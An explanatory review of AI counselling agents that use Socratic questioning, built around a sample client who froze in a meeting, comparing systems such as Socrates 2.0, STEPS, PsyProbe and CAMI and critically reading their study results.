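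CBT has a sequence for Socratic questioning, which the list does not provide. *Rethinking How We Teach Socratic Questioning* (Waltman, 2020) sets out four steps for therapists: choose which thought to work on, learn why it makes sense to the client, look with the client for what the client might be missing, and finish, as in Padesky's four stages, by comparing a summary of both sides with the original belief. Clarifying and assumption questions therefore come early, evidence questions next and alternatives after that, because an alternative offered before the evidence is only reassurance. Consequence questions fit best near the end, when the client is starting to think about what to do, although an early one can show why a belief is worth examining.

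### Eight turns with the frozen client

The client writes, "I froze in the meeting, so everyone knows I'm incompetent." The agent repeats the client's words and asks what happened from the moment they stopped talking. The client says they were presenting the budget, lost their place and said nothing for about ten seconds before the chair moved on.

In its second turn, the agent asks who "everyone" is. The client says there were six people in the room, but the one they worry about is their manager. This is Waltman's first step because it narrows the thought to what one person thinks, which is easier to check than what everyone knows.

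To find the client's assumption, the agent next asks what freezing shows about a person. The client answers, "That they don't know their stuff." The client has now stated the rule that led them to see ten seconds of silence as incompetence.

In the fourth turn, the agent looks for evidence by asking what the manager said or did afterwards. The client says the manager didn't respond at first but later asked about the March figures, and the client answered her. The client adds that two colleagues looked at each other during the silence.

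The agent now has one fact that counts against the belief, the March figures, and one that might support it. In the coding manual, Padesky asks therapists to be equally curious about facts that fit and facts that don't, so the agent uses the fifth turn to reflect the second fact without asking a question: "Two people looked at each other, and that's stayed with you." The client says they have been replaying it all evening.

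In the sixth turn the agent asks what else the look could have meant. The client says the colleagues might have thought the client was hopeless, wondered if the client was all right, or been working out who should step in, but doesn't know which. In the seventh turn the agent asks the client what they will do at the next meeting if they go on believing this. The client says they would let someone else present, then adds that nobody would ever see them do it well.

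In the eighth turn, the agent summarizes in the client's words and then asks one question: "You froze for about ten seconds. Two people looked at each other. Your manager asked about March and you answered. You're thinking of letting someone else present. How does all that fit with 'everyone knows I'm incompetent'?" After a while the client writes, "I froze and it was awful, and someone may think less of me for it. But I answered the next question, so it doesn't prove I can't do my job."

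This reframe keeps the bad part. Waltman warns that a purely positive thought is brittle if it doesn't fit the client's life, and the client would probably stop believing "They all thought I did fine" at the next odd look from a colleague. The client still doesn't know what the look meant, and further questions can't help because the client doesn't have the answer. Waltman separates things that clients overlook, which questions can bring out, from things they have never found out, often because they avoid the situations where they would learn them. This client could find out what the look meant by asking one of the two colleagues. Padesky has moved in the same direction since 1993. If a client says "I looked so weird at the party", Padesky would now have them show how they looked, photograph it with their phone and compare the photo with the image in their head.

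Real conversations don't always follow this order. A client might answer the second question with "Everyone, obviously", or take three messages to get to the manager. The agent can use the order to see what is still missing, but following it regardless of the client's answers would be like reading questions from a form.

### The same conversation, led

Suppose the agent sets out to change the client's mind instead. It asks, "Has anyone actually told you you're incompetent?" and the client says no. It asks, "So isn't it possible that nobody noticed?" The client supposes so, although they know that people noticed. The agent then asks, "And wouldn't you agree that one pause doesn't make someone bad at their job?" The client replies, "Yes, but you didn't see their faces."

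According to Padesky's manual, when a client says "Yes, but…", the therapist has usually just given advice or drawn a conclusion for them, since clients rarely say it about their own discoveries. The remedy is to return to whichever stage the therapist skipped, most often the summary or the final questions. A developer could easily program an agent to detect the phrase and return to the skipped stage.

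Every question in the led version could be answered yes or no, so the agent never learned about the March figures or the two colleagues. Its conclusion was reasonable and close to the one the client reached in the other conversation, but it addressed nothing that was bothering the client. Waltman says of this kind of therapy that a therapist who gives the client the answer will have to give it again every week.

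A question can draw attention to something a client has left out without supplying an explanation. Padesky describes a man who said his life lacked meaning and talked for ten minutes without mentioning his wife or children. The therapist asked how they fitted into the discussion, and he began to cry. His distance from his family turned out to be linked to his search for meaning. Padesky adds that another client might have said they wanted a purpose beyond their family, and the therapist would have learned from that too.

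### A therapist, a supervisor and a rater

Socrates 2.0, an agent built at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, takes people through a Socratic conversation about one belief at a time. Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2024) designed it to accompany therapy, as they explain in *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*. CBT therapists often give clients worksheets of Socratic questions to complete between sessions, but many clients don't complete them.

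The first version, Socrates 1.0, was a single model with a prompt written by clinicians and engineers. It could hold a Socratic conversation, but its replies were too long and it drifted off task as the conversation went on. After a user gave evidence for and against a belief, it would ask for the same evidence again. It also couldn't tell when the user's belief had changed enough to stop the questioning.

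Socrates 2.0 divides the work among three copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each with its own instructions and no special training:

1. The user types in a belief, and the AI therapist replies. This is the only one of the three that the user sees.
2. The AI supervisor reads the conversation and sends the therapist concrete suggestions. In one exchange that the developers show, it made three suggestions, and the therapist's next message followed the first.
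3. The AI rater estimates how strongly the user still holds the belief, and the therapist receives this estimate too.
4. The therapist uses both when it writes its next reply. If the belief isn't shifting, it can try another type of question. If the belief has weakened enough, it can bring the conversation to a close.

The supervisor is meant to keep the questions focused and stop the loops. The developers modelled it on "bug-in-ear" training, in which a human supervisor watches a trainee's session and gives advice through an earpiece. They added the rater because the earlier version tended to keep asking questions indefinitely.

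The supervisor can only improve later messages, because it takes nearly eight seconds to respond, while the therapist takes about two and the user sees its reply as soon as it is ready. The team tested the agent in more than 500 scenarios meant to provoke harmful or inappropriate replies, such as encouraging self-harm or flirting. It gave undesirable replies in under 1% of cases, and the supervisor usually corrected it within three or four exchanges, which a real user would have read.

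A different problem is that the rater estimates belief from what the user types. Someone who writes "I suppose that's true" may have changed their mind or may want the questions to end. Occasionally asking the user to rate the belief from 0 to 100 would be a useful check.

Held and colleagues report that the extra models seemed to improve the dialogue and drastically reduce endless questioning. The evidence is the developers' own testing and reading of transcripts, rather than a trial comparing versions with and without the extra models. The developers also had to stop the models from thanking each other for their valuable insights in messages shown to the user.

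### Four weeks with Socrates 2.0

In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) report on 61 adults who had free use of the agent for four weeks. The participants volunteered through social media or word of mouth, and about three quarters had been in therapy at some point. They didn't need a diagnosis, and their average symptoms were mostly below the level that would suggest one. The team had originally planned to recruit 100 users and 50 clinicians.

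Participants used the agent 6.7 times on average, with about ten exchanges per conversation. They rated it 4.26 out of 5 for feasibility and 4.16 for acceptability, and 87% said they would use it again. Symptoms of depression, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder all fell slightly (effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.33). The average score on the depression questionnaire, for example, fell from 4.0 to 3.1 out of 12. Scores for mood and psychosis symptoms didn't change reliably.

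The study had no comparison group, so the agent may have had nothing to do with the improvement. People tend to sign up for a study like this when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Held and colleagues call for randomised trials and suggest comparing the agent with ordinary CBT worksheets. They also measured symptoms and satisfaction but not whether people's beliefs had changed, although Socrates 2.0 is meant to change beliefs.

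The interviews are more informative about the questioning. Several people said the questions made them consider things they hadn't thought of. One no longer needed the agent because they knew what it would ask and could ask themselves the same questions, which is what a CBT therapist hopes for. But many found the questions repetitive, and some had wanted advice. One complained that the agent "kept asking me questions on my questions".

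Held and colleagues offer two explanations for the repetition. Socratic dialogue is a series of similar open questions, so people who expect something like ChatGPT may find it monotonous. The supervisor model, which the developers added to stop a different kind of repetition, may also contribute by pulling the conversation back to the original belief whenever the user tries to move on.

### Questions before advice

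SleepPathfinder, the insomnia agent, uses Socratic questions within a more directive treatment. CBT for insomnia asks people to do unpleasant things, such as spending less time in bed and getting up when they can't sleep, and many give up. Roh and colleagues thought people would be more likely to stick with the treatment if they examined their own thinking first. The agent explains the techniques and asks Socratic questions. It then recommends a technique, which the user can accept, swap or put off, and finally gives advice based on similar cases from human counsellors.

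To generate the questions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a dataset of Socratic questions labelled by type. For each turn, the model produced an empathetic acknowledgement, a question type, a question and a signal for how deep to go. In the example they give of the training data, the input is a claim that bipolar disorder can be managed but not cured, and the "clarity" question paired with it is "Are sleep issues a mental disorder?", a yes/no question on a different subject. A model trained on many such pairs could learn the form of a Socratic question without learning to base it on what came before.

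In a pilot, 45 students each had one session with the agent. They rated its usability 3.67 out of 5 and liked the clear information, but complained that it replied slowly, repeated its phrasing and lost context. For the next experiment, Roh and colleagues replaced the trained model with GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to get more stable responses. The experiment therefore tests the four-stage conversation but not the specialised question generator.

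Thirty people from a university, with moderate insomnia on average, used one of two versions once a day for five days. Half used the Socratic version, and half used a directive version that explained what to do. The Socratic group came to see their sleep problem as less severe, while the directive group came to see theirs as slightly more severe. Roh and colleagues interpret this as healthy reappraisal, because the Socratic group didn't think they were any less prone to sleep problems. But someone with moderate insomnia who decides that it isn't serious could also lose their reason to do the unpleasant exercises. Intentions to follow the treatment rose equally in both groups, and five days was too short to see any effect on sleep.

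In the conversation logs, about 45% of the Socratic sessions ended early, compared with none of the directive ones. People accepted the agent's advice about 5% of the time in the Socratic version and 29% in the directive version. But the Socratic group explained themselves more, using about twice as many causal words per session (32 against 15), and people who used more of these words changed their view of the problem more.

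Roh and colleagues also found that more questions from the agent were associated with less change, and concluded that the quality of the dialogue may matter more than the number of questions. This is plausible, but the correlation appears to combine both groups, and the directive agent asked questions in about twice as large a share of its turns as the Socratic one. The result may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the two versions. With 15 people in each group, the study is probably too small to separate the effect of the number of questions from that of the version.

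### Looking for the belief underneath

Sometimes the belief a client states isn't the one that matters most. Schema therapy, which is related to CBT, works on schemas, lasting negative beliefs formed in childhood. Its handbook lists 18, including "Failure", the belief that one is incompetent. *Taking STEPS Forward* (Ang, Gollapalli and Ng, 2025) presents STEPS, a system built at the National University of Singapore that uses Socratic questions to find a client's schema and then help the client reframe it. STEPS suggests messages that volunteers on online support forums can edit before sending.

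In the first phase, STEPS asks what set off the problem and what the client thought, felt and did. Then it asks for the belief behind the problem, with questions such as "What does this say about you?" Software compares the answer with 232 statements from the Young Schema Questionnaire, a standard test, and picks out schemas whose statements are close enough in meaning. STEPS checks each of these schemas with the client, so a wrong match adds only one question, provided that the client feels free to say no. If the frozen client said "It means I'm not good enough for this job", the software might pick out "Failure", and STEPS might ask whether the client often feels they don't measure up to others.

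The second phase asks for evidence, alternatives and other ways of handling the belief. STEPS follows the order schema therapy recommends, whereas the system in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) has a separate planner that decides when to ask and which question template to use.

Ang and colleagues tested STEPS on problems from 20 real forum posts. A language model played the client, and another model, GPT-4o, played a schema therapist in the comparison condition, with a prompt that described the same two phases. Two certified schema therapists and a psychology graduate rated 30 of the conversations from 0 to 6:

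| What they rated | STEPS | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and assessing schemas | 5.08 | 1.58 |
| Techniques for changing beliefs | 5.08 | 1.16 |
| Checking assumptions | 4.83 | 1.67 |
| Identifying alternatives | 5.00 | 1.75 |
| Justifying reasoning | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| Seeing the limits of a viewpoint | 5.33 | 1.25 |

The gap is very large, and the raters agreed well on the six conversations that all three scored. The gap suggests that describing a therapy in the prompt was not enough to get GPT-4o to carry it out, and that a system does much better when it requests a specific type of question at each step. However, the raters gave credit for exactly the steps that STEPS is programmed to take. The ratings are also weak evidence of how real clients would respond, because a simulated client will generally answer whatever it is asked and won't close the window as the insomnia users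 did.

Some of the questions are also leading, because they offer the client a conclusion. One example for the second phase is "Could it be that other students also struggled with the test", with the suggestion that the client is therefore not a failure. Another invites the client to focus on the fact that others value their contributions. An open question such as "How did other people find the test?" would leave room for the answer that everyone else passed easily.

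### How much people mind being challenged

In Liu and colleagues' randomised experiment, 389 adults read one of four types of reply to an imagined setback. The researchers measured belief, bad feeling and resistance, meaning how preachy, pressuring, disrespectful or overly challenging the reply seemed. Two coders scored the balanced alternatives that participants wrote, without knowing which reply each person had read. To get a top score, participants had to separate facts from inferences, give another explanation and reach a balanced conclusion.

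| Reply (number of people) | Fall in belief | Fall in bad feeling | Quality of own reframe (0–3) | Resistance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information (94) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Empathetic (98) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1.80 | 2.67 |
| Socratic (96) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.02 | 3.41 |
| Empathy, then evidence (101) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.34 | 2.84 |

Belief and bad feeling were rated from 1 to 7, and even the combined reply lowered average belief only from 4.8 to 3.8. The Socratic reply met the most resistance, although Liu and colleagues had removed anything that sounded like blame or criticism. Its resistance score of 3.41 was still below the middle of the scale, which suggests mild irritation. Starting with empathy reduced resistance to below the level for the neutral text, without weakening the effect on belief.

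The combined reply may have worked for reasons other than its order. It contained both empathy and evidence questions and was slightly longer than the others, and the researchers suggest testing a version with the order reversed. Participants also wrote their reframes straight after reading the reply, so some of the better ones may repeat its reasoning. Participants did not have to respond to the reply. In SleepPathfinder, where people had to keep answering, nearly half of the Socratic sessions ended early.

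### Four ways to ask badly

The simplest fault is asking several questions at once, as in "What did your manager do, what does that tell you about what she thinks, and how would you see it if it happened to a friend?" The client will probably answer one, and the agent then has to repeat the others or drop them. Published lists of Socratic questions may encourage this. Paul and Elder group theirs ("How do you know? Are you assuming that …? Is this a good assumption?") for a teacher to choose from, and a model with the list in its prompt may ask a whole group at once. Even Liu and colleagues' sample Socratic sentence asks for evidence on both sides at once. A limit of one question per message is easy to write into a prompt and to check.

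Padesky also wants therapists to stay silent after asking a question, and warns against rapid-fire questioning. In a chat, this means not sending a follow-up while the client is thinking. When a question needs much more time, such as "How would you like to be?", Padesky will let the client take it home and bring back an answer the following week. An agent that remembers earlier conversations could do the same.

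Questions that start with "why" can sound like blame. "Why did you freeze?" can sound like a demand for justification, and this client is already blaming themselves. "What was going on just before you froze?" gets the same information. Therapists can still ask "why", and Padesky includes "Why?" in a list of basic informational questions. But a therapist can soften the question with a warm voice and a curious look, while a text agent has only the words. SleepPathfinder's standard question for probing assumptions starts "Why do you assume …?", which a client lying awake at night would find hard to read as kind.

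Questions that are each reasonable can corner a client when asked one after another, as in a cross-examination. Paul and Elder reprint a high-school discussion about who should be punished for the Holocaust. When a student says that everyone involved in the killing should be, the teacher asks about a corporal who acted under threat, then the engineer who drove the train, then the people who typed the memos. This is good teaching because the student is defending a principle, which harder cases test, whereas the client who froze is defending themselves. If they say that competent people don't freeze and the agent replies, "What about actors? What about surgeons? What about your manager?", they will feel foolish as well as incompetent. A reflection between questions, like the one in the fifth turn, eases the pressure and lets the client change direction.

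The last fault is ignoring what the client has just said. Socrates 1.0 did this when it asked again for evidence it already had. A subtler version occurs when the client's answer doesn't fit the agent's plan. For example, the client mentions that two colleagues looked at each other, and the agent goes on to its next question about the manager. Paul and Elder tell teachers to base each question on the last answer, and Padesky tells therapists to write down the client's exact words as they go. An agent can do the same by keeping a short list of the facts the client has given and checking each new question against it. The agent can then use the list for the summary at the end.

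Paul and Elder also have a classroom rule that the teacher may only ask questions, and must answer any question with another one. This would be a mistake in counselling, because clients sometimes need a plain answer. If the client who froze in a meeting asks whether other people do too, the agent should say that many do, and then return to what happened in that meeting. Padesky expects therapists to work Socratically only when there is a belief, a plan or an experience to examine. For some clients, such as a person in crisis, it is the wrong method.

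## Choosing between reflecting and asking at each turn

A week after the meeting, the client who froze writes, "I've told my manager I won't present next month. Was that stupid?" The message contains a belief that an agent could examine, but also a direct question and probably some shame. The agent has at least six options:

| Choice | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | "You've got out of it, and part of you wishes you hadn't." | It is a guess, and it leaves the question unanswered. |
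| Ask | "What were you hoping would happen when you told her?" | The client asked first. |
| Affirm | "You told her yourself, when you could have called in sick on the day." | It may sound like approval of pulling out. |
| Inform | "Getting out of something frightening brings quick relief, but the fear usually comes back." | It may sound like "yes, it was stupid". |
| Advise | "You could offer to present just one page." | The agent doesn't know yet why the client pulled out. |
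| Stay brief | "Mm, go on." | It ignores a direct question. |

In *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), five licensed psychologists labelled what the therapist was doing in every turn of 19 transcripts of CBT and related therapies, using a list of ten moves. Their agreement averaged 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed fairly well about when a therapist was asking or reflecting, but poorly about when a therapist was challenging a belief (0.34) or strengthening the client's own reasons for change (0.19). Choosing the next move must be harder than naming one already made.

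### Two reflections before every question

The cheapest way to settle the choice is to write a rule into the prompt. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, did this for simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Their "listen-back" prompt takes the agent through a cycle:

1. The client writes something, and the agent paraphrases it in one sentence, adding a new nuance or interpretation.
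2. The client replies, perhaps with only "yes".
3. The agent paraphrases the reply, adding another layer of meaning.
4. The client replies again, and only now may the agent ask a question.

The questions come from a list of seven in a fixed order. The agent asks what troubles the client most, what the ideal outcome would be, what the client has already tried, what else they are doing about the problem, what resources could help, and what they could do straight away. Finally it encourages the client to take the first step and asks whether to end the conversation. The agent must ask all seven, even if it thinks it already has the answer. It must not reflect and ask in the same message, and it should avoid giving advice.

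This rule guarantees two reflections per question, which prevents rapid-fire questioning, but it is slow. Each question takes three messages, so the full list takes 21. The sessions in the study had ten exchanges, so a model that followed the rule exactly would have reached only the third question.

Fifteen counselling experts rated these sessions higher on most measures than sessions in which the same model, GPT-4-turbo, had only a one-line instruction to be a supportive counsellor. The experts still found the reflections shallow. Kiuchi and colleagues think this is because the prompt requires added meaning without specifying what kind, so the model mostly paraphrased. They suggest telling the model to look for implied feelings, personal values and mixed motives. The two prompts differed in many ways, so the experts may have preferred these sessions for reasons other than the two reflections,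 such as the lack of advice.

The rule would work badly for the client who pulled out of presenting. If the agent replies, "You've pulled out, and you're worried about what that says about you", and the client writes "Yes", the agent then has to add a layer of meaning to "yes" by extending its first guess or making another. It then asks what troubles the client most, though the client has just confirmed this. After three messages, the agent still hasn't said whether it thinks the decision was stupid.

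A looser rule would let the agent stay on one step for as long as necessary. *PSY-STEP* (2026) has a model write sample counselling sessions from a prompt that lists the counsellor's actions in order. The counsellor may repeat an action but may not skip one or go back. This would help a client who needs more listening, but a client who is ready to move on would still have to go through every step.

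### A planner that picks a strategy

*The Art of Socratic Inquiry* presents the Socratic Inquiry Framework, which replaces the fixed rule with a small trained planner. The framework's developers at Lanzhou University argue that models comfort people when they should be asking questions because nothing in the model sets the purpose of the next reply. The planner sets that purpose before the model replies, using two classifiers (programs that sort an input into one of several categories).

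The first classifier picks one of ten strategies: question, reflection of feelings, restatement, affirmation and reassurance, information, suggestions, role-play, self-disclosure, "others" and "unknown". A language model turns the recent conversation and the client's latest message into a list of numbers, h. The classifier then computes a score for each strategy, z = Wh + b, where W and b are values it learned in training. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier picks the most probable strategy.

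The second classifier picks one of six question patterns: definition, counter-questioning, maieutics (drawing out ideas the client half has already), dialectics, counterfactual reasoning and "other". The labelling instructions for the training data tie most patterns to a cue. Absolute words such as "always" are a cue for definition, so "everyone knows I'm incompetent" should lead to a question about who "everyone" is. "Maybe" is a cue for maieutics. A third model, the generator, then writes the reply using both classifiers' labels and the conversation.

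The first classifier matched the label in the data 72.1% of the time, but 64.8% of the strategy labels in its training corpus are "question", so a program that always answered "question" would do nearly as well on similar data. The second classifier was right 48.5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both labels are right in only about 35% of turns. A label that doesn't match the corpus isn't necessarily a bad choice, since the therapist could have done something else just as sensible.

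A more serious problem is that the generator doesn't always follow the first label. In one published example, a client can't refuse requests from two older colleagues. The planner chooses "providing information", but the generator asks how the client would like to respond. Two turns later the planner chooses "restating or paraphrasing", and the generator asks what refusing others means. All four of the agent's replies in the example are questions, and none reflects anything back, which is unsurprising because the developers fine-tuned the generator on 17,981 Socratic questions. In practice, the planner affects what kind of question the agent asks more than whether it asks one.

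Nine people tested the system, a senior counsellor and eight graduate students. Each played a client for at least ten turns and rated the replies without knowing whether the planner was on. The developers also tried removing parts of the system:

| Version | Professionalism (0–3) | Authenticity (0–3) | Proactive questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.79 | 2.82 | 0.97 |
| Without the strategy classifier | 2.52 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
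| Without the pattern classifier | 2.54 | 2.74 | 0.95 |
| Without the Socratic training data | 2.40 | 2.64 | 0.85 |
| Without either classifier | 2.64 | 2.69 | 0.56 |

The last row subtracts the developers' reported gains for the whole planner, which were 0.15 for professionalism and 0.13 for authenticity. These gains are small, and removing one classifier lowered professionalism more than removing both, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. DeepSeek R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger, scored 2.84 for professionalism with or without the planner. The planner clearly raised the score for proactive questioning, but that score rewards asking. The developers write that the key issue is whether the agent asks at the right time, but none of their measures captures timing.

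Baldo and colleagues steered models without training them. They turned each of their ten moves, such as "inquiry" or "challenge", into a tool (a named function), and the model had to call one before it replied. This roughly halved the gap between the models' mix of moves and that of human clinicians. In a given turn, the models picked the clinician's move 7 to 9 percentage points more often. Listing the same ten moves in the prompt had little effect. A model can easily ignore a list in a prompt, but a tool call forces it to choose a move. The listen-back rule, though rigid, also forces a choice.

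### Notes on what the agent doesn't know yet

A counsellor often asks a question because something is missing from their picture of the client. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University built an agent, *PsyProbe*, around this idea. It is for exploration, the first of Hill's three stages, and keeps a running case formulation, a structured summary therapists write to explain a client's problem. The formulation has six slots: presenting (the current complaint), precipitating (what set it off), perpetuating (what keeps it going), predisposing (long-standing vulnerabilities), protective (strengths and support) and impact (effects on daily life).

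After each message, the agent looks for signs of distorted thinking, such as "everyone" or "my fault", and files what the client said in the slots, with the client's words as evidence. It leaves a slot empty if the client has said nothing relevant. It then gives each slot a gap score:

gap = 0.40 × missing + 0.45 × weak evidence + 0.20 × weak source + 0.15 × not updated this turn

Each item is 1 if true and 0 if false, and any total above 1 counts as 1. Park and colleagues chose the weights from pilot sessions and a counsellor's feedback.

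Suppose the client who froze has sent two messages, the original statement and then "I've been replaying it every night." Counting a guess by the agent as weak in both evidence and source, the scores would be:

| Slot | Entry | Gap score |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting | "Everyone knows I'm incompetent" (first message) | 0.15 |
| Precipitating | Froze in the meeting (first message) | 0.15 |
| Perpetuating | Replays the meeting every night (latest message) | 0 |
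| Impact | Probably sleeping badly (the agent's guess, this turn) | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 |
| Predisposing | Empty | 1.20, cut to 1 |
| Protective | Empty | 1.20, cut to 1 |

The agent writes candidate questions for the slots with the largest gaps, such as "Have you felt like this before?" for predisposing. It is supposed to ask protective questions, such as "What has helped in the past?", only if the gap is substantial or the client has mentioned a strength, because these questions can steer the client towards solutions too early. But an empty slot always gets the maximum score, so the gap condition may not prevent many of them.

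At the start of a conversation, most slots are empty and tie at 1, so the language model has to choose between them. The scores also measure how complete the agent's notes are, which may have little to do with what is bothering the client. In the example, neither of the top two slots leads to a question about who "everyone" is.

The agent chooses two types of reply from a list of eight before it scores the gaps and writes any questions. The list includes simple and complex reflections, open and closed questions, affirmation, information and advice. The agent can't choose both types of reflection or both types of question, which makes a reflection followed by a question the natural pairing. Once it has candidate questions, it drafts a reply of two or three sentences. A separate step, the critic, then checks whether the question fits the client's last message and whether the agent has recently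 asked something similar. The critic can keep, replace or remove the question, or add one. None of the eight types is a minimal response, although a catch-all "general" type might cover one.

Park and colleagues recruited 27 people, who each discussed one personal concern by text chat with PsyProbe, a plain GPT model and a certified counsellor, once each and in random order. Sessions lasted up to 20 minutes.

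| Measure | Plain GPT | PsyProbe | Counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question rate | 0.263 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| Understanding of the core issue (1–5) | 1.15 | 3.37 | not rated |
| Quality of probing questions (0–2) | 0.95 | 1.44 | not rated |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.84 | 4.52 |
| Naturalness (1–5) | 2.87 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| Willingness to continue (0–2) | 0.33 | 1.19 | 1.59 |

Participants were much more willing to keep talking to PsyProbe than to plain GPT, and some said GPT seemed to end the conversation too early. Although PsyProbe asked questions about as often as the counsellor did, participants found it much less empathic than the counsellor and barely more empathic than plain GPT.

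The counsellor who had run the human sessions scored the agents on understanding and question quality. This person knew each client's problem first-hand, as no outside rater could, but had their own view of it and would have given lower scores to an agent that approached the problem differently. The counsellor could probably also tell the two agents apart, because one kept offering reassurance.

Plain GPT was a weak baseline. Its prompt told it to follow Rogers's principles in one to four sentences, and nothing in Park and colleagues' description of it encouraged questions. Adding the instruction "reflect, then ask one open question" might have closed much of the gap. Park and colleagues also tested versions of PsyProbe with parts removed, but they only compared the wording of the replies with the counsellor's. Removing the part that chooses between types of reply barely changed the word-overlap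 score (0.2280 without it and 0.2277 with it), though word overlap is a poor way to detect such a difference.

Park and colleagues publish one participant's three conversations. The participant was a graduate worried about falling behind friends with jobs. Plain GPT reassured the participant that everyone moves at their own pace. The participant answered that they knew this in their head but found it hard to accept. PsyProbe asked what set the anxiety off, whether it had happened before and how it affected daily life. The participant said it didn't affect daily life much. A few turns later PsyProbe asked whether it affected other activities, and the participant said it did somewhat, but that they did little besides study. PsyProbe then asked for specifics, and the participant ended the session.

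The counsellor asked about as many questions as PsyProbe but followed the client's answers. When the client mentioned having to study accounting, the counsellor asked what their degree was in, and the client said engineering. The counsellor then asked why they had switched and learned that the client had wanted to work in finance since childhood. This never came up with PsyProbe because, although one of its slots could have held the information, none would have prompted the question.

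PsyProbe runs about a dozen steps for each reply, and Park and colleagues warn that the number of model calls could make it slow.

### How ready the client is to change

In motivational interviewing (MI), the right reply depends partly on whether the client wants to change. *CAMI* describes an agent that estimates this before every reply, using three stages from a model of behaviour change: precontemplation, where the client doesn't see a problem; contemplation, where they see it but are unsure about changing; and preparation, where they are ready to act. If the stage is unclear from the conversation, the agent assumes precontemplation.

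Suppose a client froze during a presentation and now avoids presenting. "Honestly, I'm better off not doing them" suggests precontemplation, and the agent would build trust and look for something the client cares about. "I miss it, but I can't go through that again" suggests contemplation, and the agent would listen and address any mistaken beliefs. If the client says "I've offered to do five minutes in March", the agent would help with the plan.

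To find out what the client cares about, the agent works through a tree of topics with five broad branches (health, economy, relationships, law and education) and 59 specific topics at the ends. It can go deeper into a topic, switch to a neighbouring one or step back out. It then selects up to two strategies. If it selects two, it writes three replies, one for each strategy and one combining them, and chooses whichever fits the conversation best. Writing several replies is meant to stop the model from always using the strategy it tends to overuse.

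The agent inferred the client's stage correctly 93% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also simulated the clients, using the same descriptions of the stages. The clients stayed in precontemplation until the agent mentioned their hidden reason for changing, which it never did with nearly half of them. An agent that always guessed precontemplation would therefore probably have scored well too.

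Estimating readiness made little difference by itself. The agent motivated 37.9% of simulated clients with neither the readiness estimate nor the topic tree, 38.4% with the readiness estimate alone, and 53.1% with both. This pattern may come more from the simulation's design than from how counselling works, since the simulated clients only changed their minds when the agent found the right topic.

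The agent also asked too many questions, according to experts who read the transcripts. Nearly every reply contained one, and on GPT-4o the agent made 0.56 reflections per question, compared with 1.28 for human counsellors in good MI sessions. In *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers replaced most of the agent's components with a small model that writes a short private "thought" before each reply, covering the client's beliefs, wishes, emotions and trust and the strategy to use. With this method, GPT-4o made 1.17 reflections per question, against 0.76 for the older agent in the same test. General reasoning didn't have this effect; a model trained to reason step by step, but not about counselling, made only 0.27.

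### How much should an agent ask?

In the Socratic Inquiry Framework and PsyProbe, asking more questions counts as progress, whereas MI researchers want more reflections than questions. The standard MI manual recommends at least one reflection per question and preferably two. *StoryMI* likewise calls for "reflective listening over interrogation".

The argument for asking more questions relies on a figure in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, that therapists ask purposeful questions in over 64% of their turns. The figure comes from the corpus that trained the first classifier, in which questions make up 64.8% of strategy labels in the Chinese part and 64.1% overall. *Psy-Insight* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected these dialogues from books, blogs and other websites. Authors choose published cases to demonstrate a technique, and they edit out many short responses such as "mm" and "so you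 felt…". Only about 24% of the sessions are CBT, while 42% are solution-focused brief therapy, which relies heavily on questions about the future the client wants. The corpus also has roughly one label per turn, so a turn that reflects and then asks probably counts only as a question.

Other collections of human counselling give very different pictures:

| Human counsellors | Reflections per question |
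|---|---|
| Published cases (Chen and colleagues) | 0.25 |
| Poor MI sessions (*CAMI*) | 0.34 |
| MI about diet (*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*) | about 1 |
| Good MI sessions (*CAMI*) | 1.28 |
| University counselling, open questions only (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.8 |

Researchers counted in different ways, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the figures vary too widely for human counsellors' practice to settle how much an agent should ask.

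It is also unclear whether models ask too few questions or too many. Plain GPT asked too few in Park and colleagues' study, whereas Baldo and colleagues found that three models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2, asked far more than human clinicians. Most of the clinicians practised CBT or something close to it, so the models asked too many even by the standards of a tradition that uses many questions. The most likely explanation is the prompt. A model told to stress empathy tends to reassure, while one told to conduct therapy tends to ask a question in every reply. If so, developers can easily raise or lower the question rate, and matching a counsellor's rate is a modest achievement.

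Baldo and colleagues also found that the models behaved differently when continuing a human therapist's session than when leading one from the start. A test that gives a model the first half of a real session may therefore make its choices look better than they would be if it led the whole session.

The two schools also have different clients in mind. Someone ambivalent about drinking already has reasons on both sides, and a reflection can bring them out without making the client defensive. Someone who thinks that one silence proved their incompetence needs to compare that belief with the facts, which the counsellor has to ask for. The eight-turn conversation with the client who froze contained about three reflections and seven questions, a ratio of 0.43. An MI coder would mark that down, although each question followed from the last answer and the client reached their own conclusion.

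A low ratio is still a useful warning, because an agent that asks a question in every message, whatever the client says, probably isn't choosing between reflecting and asking. The ratio is less useful as a target, because an agent can reach it with empty paraphrases, as the listen-back sessions nearly did. Outcome research doesn't favour either school's count. Elliott and colleagues found almost no link between the number of reflections and how clients fared, and in Inaba's data the worst-scoring sessions had more questions.

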